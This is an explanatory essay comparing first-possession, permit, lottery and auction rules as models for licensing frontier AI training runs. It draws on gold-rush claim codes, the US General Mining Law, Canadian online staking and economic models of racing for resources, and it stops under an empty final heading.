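# First possession, permits and auctions as models for licensing frontier AI training

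## What are first possession and permits, and what would a licence to train an AI model allocate?

First possession is the legal rule that an unowned thing belongs to the first person who takes it, or who claims it in the way the law prescribes. Versions of this rule have applied to miners, hunters, whalers and homesteaders. Under a permit regime, by contrast, nobody may proceed without permission from an authority, which decides beforehand who may receive it and on what terms.

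The same choice now arises for artificial intelligence. Several proposals would require developers to obtain a licence before training the most capable AI models. Unlike a duty to report, a licence requires a rule for deciding who gets one. A rule that rewards speed may favour developers who skimp on safety, and one that limits the number of holders may protect the companies that already lead. Most experience with this problem comes from outside computing, and the example of a piece of land containing gold is enough to introduce the main ideas.

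### One plot, five ways to allocate it

Suppose a plot beside a creek holds gold, nobody owns the plot, and anyone may dig there. Economists call this an open-access resource. Eight diggers take out gold worth $256 a day, or $32 each, and each could earn $24 a day in other work. Together they earn $64 a day more than they could elsewhere, and this surplus is the plot's economic rent. The higher earnings attract more diggers, but each newcomer finds some new gold and some that the others would have found anyway. With sixteen diggers, the plot yields $384 a day, or $24 each, which leaves no rent.

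The figures are invented, but the reasoning is standard. *Property Law* (Lueck and Miceli 2004), a survey of the economics of ownership, sets it out formally. A sole owner stops hiring when one more digger would add less gold than the wage. Under open access, people keep arriving until the average take falls to the wage, by which point there are many more diggers. The rent disappears completely only when the users are many and alike. Someone who digs more cheaply than the rest still earns a surplus and so, as Lueck and Miceli point out, has a reason to keep the ground open.

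Suppose the law gives the plot to a single holder, who will hire eight diggers and keep the $64 a day. The holder could be the first to arrive. Open Casebook's *Allocation*, a teaching text on property, describes this as the common law's usual rule for things nobody has owned before, but somebody has to define "first". In *Pierson v. Post*, a New York case of 1805, Lodowick Post was chasing a fox with hounds when Jesse Pierson killed it and carried it off. The majority held that pursuit alone gave Post no property in the animal, and Justice Tompkins thought a looser test would cause quarrels and lawsuits. Justice Livingston, dissenting, asked who would keep a pack of hounds if an intruder could take the fox at the end of the hunt. On the creek, the act that counts might be sighting the gold, driving in a stake, registering at an office or digging, and prospectors will hurry to do whichever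 one the law chooses.

The law must also define what the winner gets. Lueck and Miceli contrast a rule that gives a hunter only the bison he has killed with one that gives him the living herd. Similarly, people race to claim a plot of land containing gold if the winner gets the whole plot, but race to dig if they own only the gold they carry away.

An official could instead choose the holder, and can consider things a race does not reveal, such as whether an applicant knows how to mine and will keep the waste out of the water downstream. Applicants will then spend money lobbying the official. A lottery avoids both the rush and the lobbying, but it attracts people who do not intend to mine, because a ticket is worth having if the winner may sell the plot.

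At an auction, a bidder who expects to earn $64 a day will pay up to the present value of that income, so the treasury collects much of the rent. Legal scholars have often recommended auctions as the efficient method, but Lueck and Miceli are less enthusiastic. The state must first secure the land, survey it and decide how large the parcels should be, and it must police them afterwards. Interest groups will also try to influence the rules of the sale. For Lueck and Miceli, the choice depends on whether an auction's total costs exceed those of the race it replaces.

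Finally, the law could divide the plot among the sixteen people already digging, in proportion to what each has taken out so far. This is called grandfathering. Regulators have used it for fishing quotas, based on past catches, and for the American sulphur dioxide permits of the 1990s, based on past emissions. Some economists describe this as giving the permits away. Lueck and Miceli classify it as first possession because it rewards those who came early. They see some merit in it, since it protects early users' investments and avoids the expense of an auction. But a digger who expects such a rule has a good reason to dig faster before it takes effect.

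### Four questions for any regime

Besides who has priority, a regime has to settle how many rights exist, what keeps a right in force, and whether the holder may sell it. These four questions apply to fish and AI models as much as to gold.

The number of rights is a choice even when the amount of gold is fixed. One creek could be a single large plot or be divided into forty small ones. Smaller plots let more people in, up to the point where a plot is too small to be worth working. Courts generally require less effort to keep a right than to claim one, but the law has developed specific "use it or lose it" rules for minerals, water and trademarks. A duty of this kind, to do work, reach a milestone or pay a fee, is called a diligence condition. Lueck and Miceli find that the law routinely allows transfer where first possession gives someone an entire resource, but tends to restrict transfer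 where it gives only what a person can capture.

The answers interact, so it is risky to judge a regime by its priority rule alone. A lottery with free resale leaves the plot with much the same holders as an auction would, but the sale price goes to the lottery winner instead of the treasury. If the lottery instead forbids resale and imposes a strict diligence condition, a winner who cannot mine has to give the plot back.

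### Training runs, and why regulators count computation

The AI models discussed here are very large sets of numbers, called parameters. A developer shows the model huge amounts of data, and a computer adjusts the parameters little by little to improve the model's outputs. This computation is called a training run. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached, so the models that qualify change as the technology advances.

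Regulators usually measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP (floating-point operations). According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one A100, an AI chip made by NVIDIA, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its rated speed, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 10,000 of these chips for a year. They estimate that the computation would cost roughly $70 million, on an optimistic assumption about rental prices and without counting staff or earlier experiments.

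Two thresholds recur in the law. *Article 51* of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" when its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's statute, reproduced in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, defines a frontier model by a threshold ten times higher, 10²⁶, and counts later fine-tuning towards it. Crossing either threshold brings duties such as assessing risks and reporting incidents, but does not require a licence. Proposals for international agreements go further. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them and separates "strict" thresholds, above which nobody may train, from "regulated" ones, above which a developer needs a licence or must accept monitoring. Two of the eight would regulate training above 10²⁵ operations and prohibit it above 10²⁷, so licensing would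 apply to runs in between.

Heim and Koessler give several reasons for counting operations, even though the worry is about what a model can do. Computation is cheap to measure, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the developer's secrets. More computation costs more money, so a high threshold does not affect small firms. A developer who uses less computation with the same methods gets a weaker model. For licensing, the most important reason is that a developer can estimate the computation before the run begins, whereas nobody can test the abilities of a model that does not yet exist. A licensing authority must decide before the run, so it needs a measure that is available by then. California's statute requires the Department of Technology to consider whether the definitions can be applied in advance, along with simplicity and outside verification, when it reviews them each year.

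Computation is a poor measure of danger. Heim and Koessler describe how it correlates with a model's prediction error, error with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is loose. They would use a threshold only as a first filter to pick out models for closer testing, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes a similar recommendation. The correlations have since weakened. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that a model can gain ability after training by using more computation on each answer, through longer reasoning or repeated attempts, and suggests that a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ training operations might then need only 10²⁴. Such a model would fall below both legal thresholds. The EU's law partly addresses this by letting the European Commission also designate a model based on its capabilities.

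A crude threshold may be good enough if crossing it only obliges a developer to apply for a licence, and the authority then examines the developer's safeguards. This weakness matters more if the law rations computation itself, because the whole scheme then depends on the crude measure.

### Three things a "licence to train" could be

People use "licence to train an AI model" for at least three arrangements. One is a qualification licence, which goes to every applicant who meets a standard, with no limit on the number of holders. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an arrangement of this kind, in which only developers who submit to oversight may train potentially risky frontier systems. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how AI chips could enforce it by refusing to carry out a very large run without a cryptographic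 licence, which an authority would issue after an audit. The licence could expire after a set time, so the authority could withdraw it by declining to renew it. The same hardware could instead require a signature for each run, so that each permission would cover a single run rather than every run made while a licence lasts.

Under a fixed-number licence, the law creates a limited number of licences, say five, and needs a rule for choosing among qualified applicants. Any of the ways of allocating the gold plot could again serve as that rule.

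A compute permit entitles its holder to a stated amount of training computation out of a capped total. Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes making these permits tradable and applying a risk multiplier. If a regulator set a developer's multiplier at 1.5, a run of 10²⁶ operations would require permits for 1.5 × 10²⁶. The cap doesn't fix the number of developers, so a yearly cap of 10²⁸ could allow ten runs of 10²⁷ or a hundred of 10²⁶. Related schemes cover activities other than training. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a plan by Larsen and colleagues to sell permits for building computing hardware, and *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) would cap the computation used by deployed models.

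| | Qualification licence | Fixed-number licence | Compute permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has priority? | Nobody on paper; in practice, perhaps the earliest applicant | Whoever the chosen rule favours | Buyers at auction, or past users under grandfathering |
| How many rights exist? | As many as there are qualified applicants | A set number of licences | A set amount of computation, with any number of holders |
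| What keeps a right alive? | Continuing to meet the standard | The standard, and possibly a diligence condition | Little, since a run uses the permit up |
| May the holder sell it? | Hardly, since the audit concerned that developer | A choice for the law, perhaps limited to qualified buyers | Yes, in Christoph's version |

Only the fixed-number licence and the compute permit create scarcity by law. A qualification licence can still create it unintentionally if applications arrive faster than the regulator can review them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* expected few such problems, since only a few companies could manage a frontier run, and only once or twice a year. But the number of applications could be much higher under a fixed threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, dates the first model above 10²⁶ to February 2025 and projects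 about 30 notable ones by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, an average of more than one new model a week over those three years.

An office that reviews licence applications in order of arrival reintroduces first possession, because the first developers to apply get the first places in the queue. An early place is valuable because the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's estimate. At that rate, a developer who waits six months will find frontier runs more than twice as large. Developers therefore have a reason to file early, with the safety work half done, and fix the gaps later. The office could weaken this incentive with a filing window, a set period in which all applications count as simultaneous, though it would still have to decide which to review first.

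The method of allocation matters more when the number of licences is fixed. Suppose a government offers five licences and eight companies want one. If the first five adequate applications win, a company that waits for the results of a long safety test may lose its place to one that ran a short test. If the licences go to the five companies with the largest past training runs, nobody gains by filing early, but the other three are shut out, however careful they are, unless the law lets them buy a licence and one of the five agrees to sell. An auction would also remove the advantage of filing early, but it would favour the companies that can raise the most money, which may be the same five.

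## How does claim-staking for minerals work, and what has it produced?

Claim-staking applies first possession to minerals. A prospector marks a plot, records it and gains the right to mine it. The American version began in the California gold rush, where miners wrote the rules themselves. Congress later built those rules into a federal law that still governs gold, copper and lithium on public land. Miners in the gold camps had to keep digging to hold a claim, but most holders today only have to pay a yearly fee.

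### The rules of the gold camps

James Marshall found gold at Sutter's mill in January 1848. Less than three weeks later Colonel Richard Mason, who commanded the American forces in California, abolished the Mexican rules for acquiring mines and put nothing in their place. The land belonged to the federal government, so the miners were trespassers, but nobody evicted them. *Gold Rush Legacy* (Clay and Wright, 2012) explains that the government had already tried and failed to collect royalties from lead miners in the Midwest, and it had even less hope of enforcing its rights three thousand miles away.

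In the first season, ground was plentiful and hardly anyone held a claim. *Gold Rushes Are All the Same* (McDowell, 2012) retells a witness's story of a man who struck gold while digging a hole for a tent pole. About forty miners were soon digging around him, and he had no right to keep them away. Custom then began to protect a hole in progress, so a miner could leave his tools in it while he fetched provisions. McDowell compares this right to a coffee shop customer's hold on an armchair, which survives a short absence if the customer leaves a coat on the seat.

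California's population reached about 107,000 by the end of 1849, and custom was no longer enough, so miners in each district met and wrote codes. The first codes allowed claims of 10 to 15 feet square, about the size of the holes people were already digging, and many allowed each miner only one. A miner who stopped work for longer than the code permitted lost the claim, and the codes allowed anyone who did not already have one to take it over, a practice known as claim-jumping.

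The rules varied by district. Umbeck (1977) reproduces those of Jackass Gulch in *The California Gold Rush*. A claim there could be up to 100 feet square, and once there was enough water to work it, a miner forfeited it after five days' absence unless he was ill or had another good excuse. A jury of five settled disputes. *The Extralegal Origins of First Possession*, a study of 128 codes, describes one district that required work on one day in three and another that required each miner to dig a ditch a foot wide and a foot deep within three days of staking. Districts allowed larger claims over the years, probably because fewer newcomers were arriving and the remaining ground was poorer.

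The work rules stopped people from holding ground they were not using in the hope of selling it later. Miners who explained the system said that it gave everyone an equal chance and kept a few "capitalists" from taking over the diggings. However, some codes restricted foreign miners, and in 1850 the state charged noncitizens $20 a month for a licence to mine. McDowell finds almost no fighting over claims among Americans, but they did use force to drive out other ethnic groups.

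Similar rules have appeared in places with no connection to California. In the Brazilian gold rush of the 1980s, miners held claims by arriving first and working the ground, and they largely ignored the state. McDowell concludes that geology matters more than national culture. Where gold lies near the surface and anyone can extract it with cheap tools, owners and officials cannot keep miners out.

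### Secure property or constant turnover?

Economic historians disagree about what the Californian codes achieved. Umbeck, who collected nearly 200 of them, regards each code as a contract that created private property. Negotiating and enforcing such a contract takes time and effort, so it is worth doing only when the land is valuable enough. In 1848 a miner who found a place crowded could move upstream, and Umbeck found no agreement from that year that gave an individual his own plot. Such agreements appeared in 1849, when crowds arrived and good ground became scarce.

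Umbeck offers evidence that the contracts worked. Miners spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on ditches and sluices that might not pay for months or years. Buyers paid thousands of dollars for the richer claims. When Congress offered full legal title in 1866, hardly anyone applied, and gold output stayed between about $17 million and $18 million a year from 1865 to 1871. Umbeck reasons that federal recognition should have made a visible difference if the miners' rights had been insecure.

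Clay and Wright read the codes differently. In *Order Without Law?* (2004), they argue that the codes gave as much attention to claim-jumpers as to claim holders, and that this led to chronic insecurity and litigation. Their later chapter analyses the 52 codes that survive from 1850 to 1852. All 52 limited the size of a claim, 47 dealt with how many claims a miner could hold by occupation, and 42 required the miner to work the claim. Only four defined abandonment, so miners could dispute, for example, whether a man who was ill or waiting for water had given up his claim.

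According to Clay and Wright, jumping was the most common way to acquire a claim. Miners were searching for a few rich deposits, and most miners tried a spot, found it disappointing and moved on. They needed rules for taking over abandoned ground at least as much as protection for the ground they held. People without claims could also attend the meetings and vote, and they had no reason to let the first arrivals keep a whole district.

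One of Umbeck's examples supports this reading. The early miners on one river bar had taken large claims, and the newcomers who outnumbered them called a meeting and voted to cut every claim to forty feet. Miners then chose plots in order of arrival until none were left. This may have been unusual, since Umbeck found only one case in which outsiders outnumbered an entire district. But it shows how much a claim depended on the consent of people without claims.

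The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A miner had a fairly secure right to a claim while he was digging but could lose it within days of stopping. Umbeck's best evidence concerns ditches, sluices and rich claims, which were worth holding for years, and his output figures come from well after the rush. Clay and Wright's account better fits the ordinary surface claims of the early 1850s. The codes show how such claims could change hands, but not how often they did.

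This turnover kept mining open to latecomers, which matters for any licensing scheme meant to admit new firms. It worked because claims were small and a new arrival could start with a pan and a shovel. It also relied on neighbours being able to see whether someone was working their claim.

### How Nevada's law became more precise

Deep mining put more strain on the rules. *Government Support of Private Claims to Public Minerals* (Libecap, 1979) traces their development in western Nevada, where about a hundred miners relied on verbal agreements until 1859. The Comstock Lode, a band of quartz rich in silver and gold, was discovered there in January of that year. Individual yields rose from $5 to $100 a day, and by 1861 the population had reached 20,000. Three districts along the lode adopted written rules within two years of the discovery.

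The rules at Gold Hill gave each miner 300 feet along the exposed vein and the right to follow that section underground, even beneath someone else's claim. Lawyers call this an extralateral right. Nobody could tell from the surface where a vein would lead, so a miner with rights only to the ore beneath his own plot might dig an expensive tunnel and find that the vein had crossed the boundary.

The same right made underground boundaries uncertain, and people took advantage of this by staking claims parallel to the lode, next to successful mines. Few of these claims produced much. When the neighbouring mine struck ore, the claim holders argued that the ore was theirs, and the mine's owners had to go to court or pay them off. One leading mine, the Ophir, was a party to 37 lawsuits between 1861 and 1866.

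Libecap estimates that litigation came to 11% of the leading mines' production costs. This is a rough figure, based on an official's estimate that all parties had spent $9 million on lawsuits and an assumption that the mines paid half. A measure of what the uncertainty cost everyone would include the other half, bringing the total to about 21% of the mines' production costs.

The Comstock produced $257,000 worth of ore in 1859 and $16 million worth in 1864. As production grew, the law became more detailed. The legislature required written contracts for sales of claims, let judges send surveyors and referees into disputed mines, and set a time limit on reviving old claims. The courts fell behind, and in August 1864 more than 300 cases were waiting for three judges, one of whom was ill. Dissatisfaction with the courts helped build support for statehood, which Nevada gained that October.

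Libecap's *Economic Variables and the Development of the Law* (1978) tests the connection between the value of mines' output and the precision of mining law. Libecap built an index that rose whenever a statute or court ruling made some category of mining law more precise, and compared its growth with the value of output. The major refinements came before 1868, and legal activity fell off once they had removed most of the uncertainty. Libecap acknowledges that building such an index requires personal judgement, but the timing fits the idea that people pay for clearer rights when they have more to lose.

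Clearer rights also suited the people who already held the best ground. The time limit on old claims mainly protected established mines. William Stewart, a former lawyer for several of these mines, became a senator and sponsored the federal mining act of 1866, which confirmed the local rules and charged no royalty. The owners did not gain a monopoly, partly because they kept fighting one another for control of the mines.

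### The law of 1872, step by step

Congress replaced the 1866 act with the General Mining Law of 1872, which is still in force. It covers "hardrock" minerals such as gold, silver, copper, uranium and lithium. Congress moved oil and gas to a leasing system in 1920.

A prospector needs no permission to look for minerals on federal land unless the government has withdrawn it from mining, as it has in most national parks. The Bureau of Land Management's *Public Land Statistics 2025* (2026) reports that the agency administers about 243 million acres of surface land and 713 million acres of minerals below ground, although much of this is not open to staking.

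Prospectors who have not yet found anything have limited protection. While they occupy the ground and are actively searching, the courts will protect them from rivals who enter by force or stealth. That protection ends when they stop searching, much as a miner's right to a hole did in 1849.

A claimant gets full rights only by discovering a "valuable mineral deposit". The long-standing test is whether a person of ordinary prudence would be justified in spending more time and money on the site, with a reasonable prospect of developing a mine. In *United States v. Coleman* (1968), the Supreme Court also approved a test of whether the mineral can be extracted and sold at a profit. People often stake a claim before making a discovery. Such a claim may keep rivals away for a time, but the government can challenge its validity.

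The claimant then "locates" the claim, the legal term for staking it, by posting a notice and marking the boundaries on the ground. A lode claim, which covers a vein, may be up to 1,500 feet long and 600 feet wide, or a little over 20 acres. The claimant must then record the claim with the county and, under filing instructions from the Bureau of Land Management (2026), with the agency within 90 days. A February 2026 fee sheet from the Bureau of Land Management (2026) puts the initial cost of a lode claim at $274, made up of a $25 processing fee, a $49 location fee and the first $200 annual fee.

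To keep the claim, the holder pays $200 every year by the start of September. Holders with no more than ten claims nationwide may seek a waiver and do work instead, according to a guide from Datamine, a mining software company. The Bureau of Land Management's *Annual Maintenance and Assessment* says they must spend at least $100 per claim on labour or improvements. A holder who neither pays nor files for the waiver in time forfeits the claim, according to the bureau's 2025 notice to miners in California, *Public land mining claim fees and waivers due Sept. 2*.

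The $100 work requirement dates from the 1872 law, when that sum paid for a substantial amount of labour. It pays for very little now. The annual fee has kept its value better. According to a Federal Register notice, it rose from $100 in 1993 to $125 in 2004 and $140 in 2009, with each rise based on consumer prices.

In return, the holder gets the exclusive right to the minerals, may sell the claim, and owes the federal government no royalty on what the mine produces. Claimants could once buy the land too, but Congress has suspended these sales each year since 1994. A large mine also needs separate approval and an environmental review, so the first claimant gets only the right to apply to mine the site, and the government decides whether and how the mining goes ahead.

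Rivals can still challenge a holder who has paid every fee. Fennemore, a law firm, warns that a claim is vulnerable if its markers are missing or its notices are illegible, and that the agency does not settle disputes between claimants. When demand for minerals is high, these defects encourage others to stake the same ground, much as idle claims attracted claim jumpers in the 1850s.

### Speculation in claims

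Replacing the work requirement with a fee makes it cheap to hold land without mining it. At current rates, a company could record 500 lode claims, covering more than 10,000 acres, for $137,000 and keep them for $100,000 a year, or less than $10 an acre. The Wilderness Society, a conservation group, points out that there is no limit on how many claims one owner may hold. The gold camps' rules discouraged this, because a miner could not profit from a hundred plots if he had to be present on each.

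High Country News (2023) reports that low fees let a speculator stake a large area, pay the annual charge, and wait for the price of lithium or uranium to rise before selling. The speculator need not intend to open a mine. A company that wants to explore the area must buy the claims or look elsewhere.

The Center for Western Priorities' *More new mining claims staked in NM in past 4 years* (2026) reports more than 12,000 new claims in New Mexico over four years, three times as many as in the previous century. The 2026 total had already set a single-year record by late July. The Center, which campaigns for conservation, links the rush to the Trump administration's support for mining. That can't be the whole explanation, since the four-year period began well before the administration took office in January 2025. The count for the previous century may also be too low, because miners have had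 to record claims with the federal government only since a 1976 statute, and claims that lapsed before then may be missing.

Neither the number of new claims nor the number of claims without a mine shows how many people are speculating. A claim may have no mine because exploration failed, as most exploration does. Libecap lists forty mines on the Comstock, one of the richest lodes ever found, and thirteen of them had produced nothing by the end of 1865. One of the thirteen, the Bullion, had raised $500,000 from its shareholders over the same period, so its owners were plainly not just waiting for the price to rise. Measuring speculation would require information about the work done on each claim, which the payment of a $200 fee does not provide.

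### The dispute over reform

Critics have wanted to replace the 1872 law for decades. In 1974 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, urged lawmakers to modernise it. A group of federal agencies produced the most detailed recent plan in September 2023. The Department of the Interior's *Biden-Harris Administration Report Outlines Reforms Needed to Promote Responsible Mining* (2023) summarises the plan's more than 60 recommendations, the most important of which was to move from claims to leases.

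Under the plan, a company would nominate a parcel of land instead of staking it. The public would comment, and companies would then bid for the lease. The winner would pay a bonus and a regular rent until mining began. High Country News reports that the group also proposed higher fees on existing claims to discourage speculation, and a royalty of 4% to 8%, compared with at least 12.5% for oil, gas and coal. Agencies could refuse operators with bad records.

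The mining industry replied that explorers need secure rights to a site from discovery to mining. An explorer may spend years and a great deal of money on sites that turn out to be worthless, and can afford this only if a successful find is certain to belong to the finder. Competitive leasing makes that less certain, because a company that nominates a parcel reveals its interest to rivals, who may then outbid it. Republican Senator John Barrasso of Wyoming and Democratic Senators Catherine Cortez Masto and Jacky Rosen of Nevada objected to the proposals.

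The industry's argument is stronger against auctions than against royalties or higher fees, which would make a discovery less profitable without giving it to somebody else. The present system also gives claimants less security than the argument implies. A claimant who has found nothing yet has only weak protection, and one who has found ore still needs approval to mine it. A leasing system could also protect explorers, for example by giving them an exclusive permit to search and a right to the lease if they succeed.

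The group proposed protecting existing claims during the change. This form of grandfathering gives anyone who expects reform a reason to stake as much land as possible before the new rules take effect.

Federal policy has since moved in the other direction. In March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to increase mineral production, one of several measures to make mining on public land easier. The agency's 2026 forms still describe the old sequence of staking, recording and annual payment. The fee has risen from $165 to $200 since the 2023 report, but this was an inflation adjustment under the existing rules.

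### Canada, where staking moved online

Several Canadian provinces inherited a similar system, known there as free entry, and made it even cheaper. British Columbia moved staking online in 2005. Anyone with an inexpensive "free miner" certificate could select squares on a digital map, pay C$1.75 a hectare and receive a claim. Nobody had to visit the land or drive in a post, and no official considered the application. Ontario opened an online system in 2018.

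A prospector in the bush can stake only so much ground in a day. Online staking removed that limit and let people acquire rights in the territory of Indigenous nations without those nations' knowledge. First Nations in Ontario complained that they could not keep up with the volume of claims, and in 2024 the Chiefs of Ontario called for a one-year moratorium.

The main legal challenge came from the Gitxaała Nation, on the north coast of British Columbia, which objected to claims the province had granted on Banks Island between 2018 and 2020. The Ehattesaht First Nation brought a similar case. The province argued that staking a claim affected the land too little to require consultation. In September 2023 the Supreme Court of British Columbia ruled that the province had to consult the nations before granting a claim, because a claim could harm their asserted rights by giving its holder an interest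 in the minerals and permission to disturb the land. The court left the existing claims in place and gave the government 18 months to design a new process.

That process took effect in March 2025. The province no longer grants a claim automatically when someone applies. It first consults the First Nations whose territory the claim would affect, which it expected to take roughly three to four months, and then an official makes a decision. British Columbia added a permit decision to staking rather than replacing staking with auctions.

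The Gitxaała appealed because the lower court had rejected part of their case, arguing that a 2019 provincial statute had given legal force to the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. In December 2025 a majority of the province's Court of Appeal agreed, and declared the automatic claims system inconsistent with the Declaration's article on consultation and consent over projects that affect Indigenous lands and resources. One judge dissented, saying the courts should not decide whether the province's laws match the Declaration.

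## Why does a first-come rule make people race, and how much does the race cost?

A first-come rule encourages people to claim a resource before it is worth using, because anyone who waits for the right moment may lose it to somebody else. In the starkest version of a simple economic model, equally capable competitors claim the resource so early that the race uses up its entire rent. Economists call this loss rent dissipation, and they disagree about how often it is complete.

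### The owner's date and the racers' date

The model began with Barzel (1968), who argued in *Optimal timing of innovations* that inventors who compete for priority may apply their discoveries too soon. In *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing*, Haddock (1986) applied the same reasoning to land.

Suppose a plot of land needs a single investment, I, before it yields anything. Afterwards it yields R a year forever, and R grows at rate g as demand rises. The interest rate, r, is higher than g. Under the first-come rule, whoever invests first owns the plot.

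Someone who already owns the plot can choose when to invest. Waiting another year costs the owner that year's yield, R, but saves a year's interest on the investment, rI. The owner therefore waits as long as R is below rI, and invests when

R = rI.

Racers cannot choose so freely. A yield that starts at R and grows at g has a present value of R/(r − g). Once this exceeds I, claiming the plot is profitable, and a racer who holds out for a larger profit will lose it to one who accepts less. Equal racers therefore enter when R/(r − g) equals I, or

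R = (r − g)I.

Because r − g is smaller than r, racers claim the plot earlier than they would without a race. At that earlier date, the plot is worth exactly what it costs to claim.

Suppose R is 10 today, g is 3%, r is 8% and I is 200. The owner waits until the plot yields 16 a year, which takes about 15.7 years. The plot is then worth 16/0.05, or 320, so the owner gains 120 after paying 200. That gain is worth about 34 today. Racers need a yield of only 10, so they enter at once, pay 200 for a plot worth 200, and gain nothing.

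| Year of investment | Yearly yield at that date | Surplus, in today's money |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (racers) | 10.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 11.6 | 22 |
| 10 | 13.5 | 31 |
| 15.7 (owner) | 16.0 | 34 |
| 20 | 18.2 | 33 |
| 30 | 24.6 | 26 |

The missing 34 is lost, not transferred to someone else. The racer's 200 could have earned 16 a year elsewhere, and the plot yields less than that for the first 15.7 years. Those early shortfalls have a present value of 34, which cancels out the later gains. The plot still produces its crop, but claiming it early costs so much that no net gain remains.

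In this example, investing too early costs much more than investing too late. An investment made 15.7 years before the best date loses the whole surplus, while one made 14 years after it loses only about a quarter. The gap between the date when racers invest and the best date depends only on the interest rate and the yield's growth rate, and widens as growth speeds up. If the yield grew at 5% a year instead of 3%, racers would invest almost 20 years too early.

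In Haddock's example, farmers in the East earn 200 a year and are considering an empty plot in the West. The plot would yield less than 200 at first, but its yield rises by 10 a year. Ideally, somebody would move when it reaches 200. With interest at 10%, the first-come rule instead leads a farmer to move ten years earlier, when the plot yields only 100. He gives up 100 in the first year, 90 in the second and so on, and in present value these losses equal the entire later gain.

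Uncertainty about what rivals know can make people move even sooner. Haddock describes a farmer who knows that a plot is better than most people believe, but does not know what his rivals have found out. If he dislikes risk, he may claim the plot as soon as he expects to break even. His better information then brings him no profit, although at an auction it would have helped him outbid the others and use the plot at the right time.

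A title that expires gives people less reason to race, and Haddock explains the limited life of patents this way. If title to the plot in the numerical example lasted 20 years and the plot then returned to the public, racers would wait about 15.3 years, almost as long as the secure owner would. They would still only break even, but the public would receive the surplus when the title expired. A ten-year title would delay them for 31 years, which is too long. Officials rarely have the information about costs and future values needed to choose the right term, and Haddock doubts that a single patent term can suit every invention.

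### When one claimant has an advantage

The loss is smaller when the racers are not equal. *The Rule of First Possession and the Design of the Law* (Lueck 1995) makes differences between claimants central to its analysis. Suppose one claimant can develop the plot for 200, while the closest rival would have to spend 250. The rival will not enter until the plot yields 12.5 a year, about 7.4 years from now. The lower-cost claimant can wait until just before then and keep about 28 of the possible 34. If the closest rival would have to spend 320 or more, the lower-cost claimant can wait the full 15.7 years and keep all 34.

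The cost of the race therefore depends heavily on how closely matched the two strongest competitors are, and one strong rival adds more to it than ten weak ones. Lueck argues that the law tends to limit racing by awarding possession when claimants differ most. This is often early, when few people have noticed the resource or know how to use it.

Lueck and Miceli point out that a leader's advantage may not last, because rivals can spend money to match the leader's methods, and that the leader may have spent heavily to get ahead. Both kinds of spending are part of the race and can use up the rent that the advantage seemed to protect. An advantage that comes from unusual talent or luck is harder to copy. Lueck and Miceli also cite game theorists who found that when competitors know one another's abilities, the weaker ones may not enter at all. This result seems to require a leader who can respond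 to a challenge in time, which isn't possible if the leader leaves a plot empty and learns of a rival only after the rival has title.

This makes it hard to slow a race while keeping it open to newcomers. In the example, the surplus survives because rivals pose little threat to the leader, who keeps all of it. Helping rivals catch up would make the race happen sooner.

New competitors are not always wasteful, however. Haddock compares the race for land with a monopolist's market, where a new firm increases output and lowers prices, so buyers gain more than the monopolist loses. A newcomer to a race for one plot adds no land and only raises the cost of getting it. When companies race for a right and also sell competing products, another entrant can have both effects.

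### Claiming a whole resource or capturing part of it

In Lueck's terms, a living herd of bison is a stock, and the animals hunters kill this year are a flow from it. People who race to claim a stock waste money beforehand but don't harm the resource, while people who race for the flow overuse the resource because nobody has a reason to leave anything for later.

Oliar and Stern (2019) describe a fishery in *Right on Time* that works like the gold diggers' creek. Three boats would produce the largest surplus, $10 a day. Six boats can still cover their costs, but the surplus then falls to $1 a day.

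A limit on the total catch would protect the fish but would not end the race. Haddock explains that if the limit makes fishing more profitable, it will attract more boats. The boats cannot increase the total catch, so their owners spend money on catching fish before anyone else does. Ending the race requires control over who catches the fish and how quickly, as well as how many.

The law can sometimes choose whether to apply first possession to a stock or a flow. Lueck and Miceli give the example of groundwater. If landowners own whatever they pump to the surface, each has a reason to pump quickly. Giving the first user a permanent right to withdraw a measured quantity each year removes that reason, but it gives people a reason to establish their rights early.

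### Should the law reward the chase or the capture?

A first-possession rule must specify how far a claimant has to get to win the race. Oliar and Stern find that property law has generally awarded the resource either to the first person to make a serious commitment to pursuing it or to the first to bring it under control.

Nineteenth-century whalers used two rules of first possession. Right whales were slow and docile, and a crew owned one only while a harpoon and line held it to their boat. Sperm whales fought and dived, and crews often had to cut the line to avoid sinking, so a sperm whale belonged to the first crew to harpoon it, as long as they kept up the chase. No whaling community gave a whale to the first crew to lower a boat. That rule would have rewarded crews who could not finish the hunt. No community waited until the whale was dead to decide who owned it, since a latecomer could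 then have profited from another crew's work.

An early award may go to someone who cannot make good use of the resource. Oliar and Stern cite George Selden, who obtained a patent on the automobile before Henry Ford but, according to his critics, did little to advance the industry. In 1911 a court held that Ford had not infringed the patent.

A late award can prolong the race and also discourage people from entering. Oliar and Stern imagine a drug that would bring in $1.5 billion but take five years and $1 billion to develop. A company may not try if it fears a rival will file for the patent first. The fishermen face less risk because each can expect a share of the catch. A race with a single prize can therefore attract too few competitors as well as too many.

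Competitors also need to know when the race has ended, or they will go on spending. This is a reason to award the right for an act that everyone can recognise. The United States moved towards such a test with a 2011 patent reform. Patently-O's *First Possession and Intellectual Property* (2026) explains that the old system favoured the first person to conceive of an invention, provided she worked diligently to complete it. The new one favours the first inventor to file an application. Filing is easier to prove than conception, but the new rule gives inventors a reason to hurry.

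### How much of the surplus disappears?

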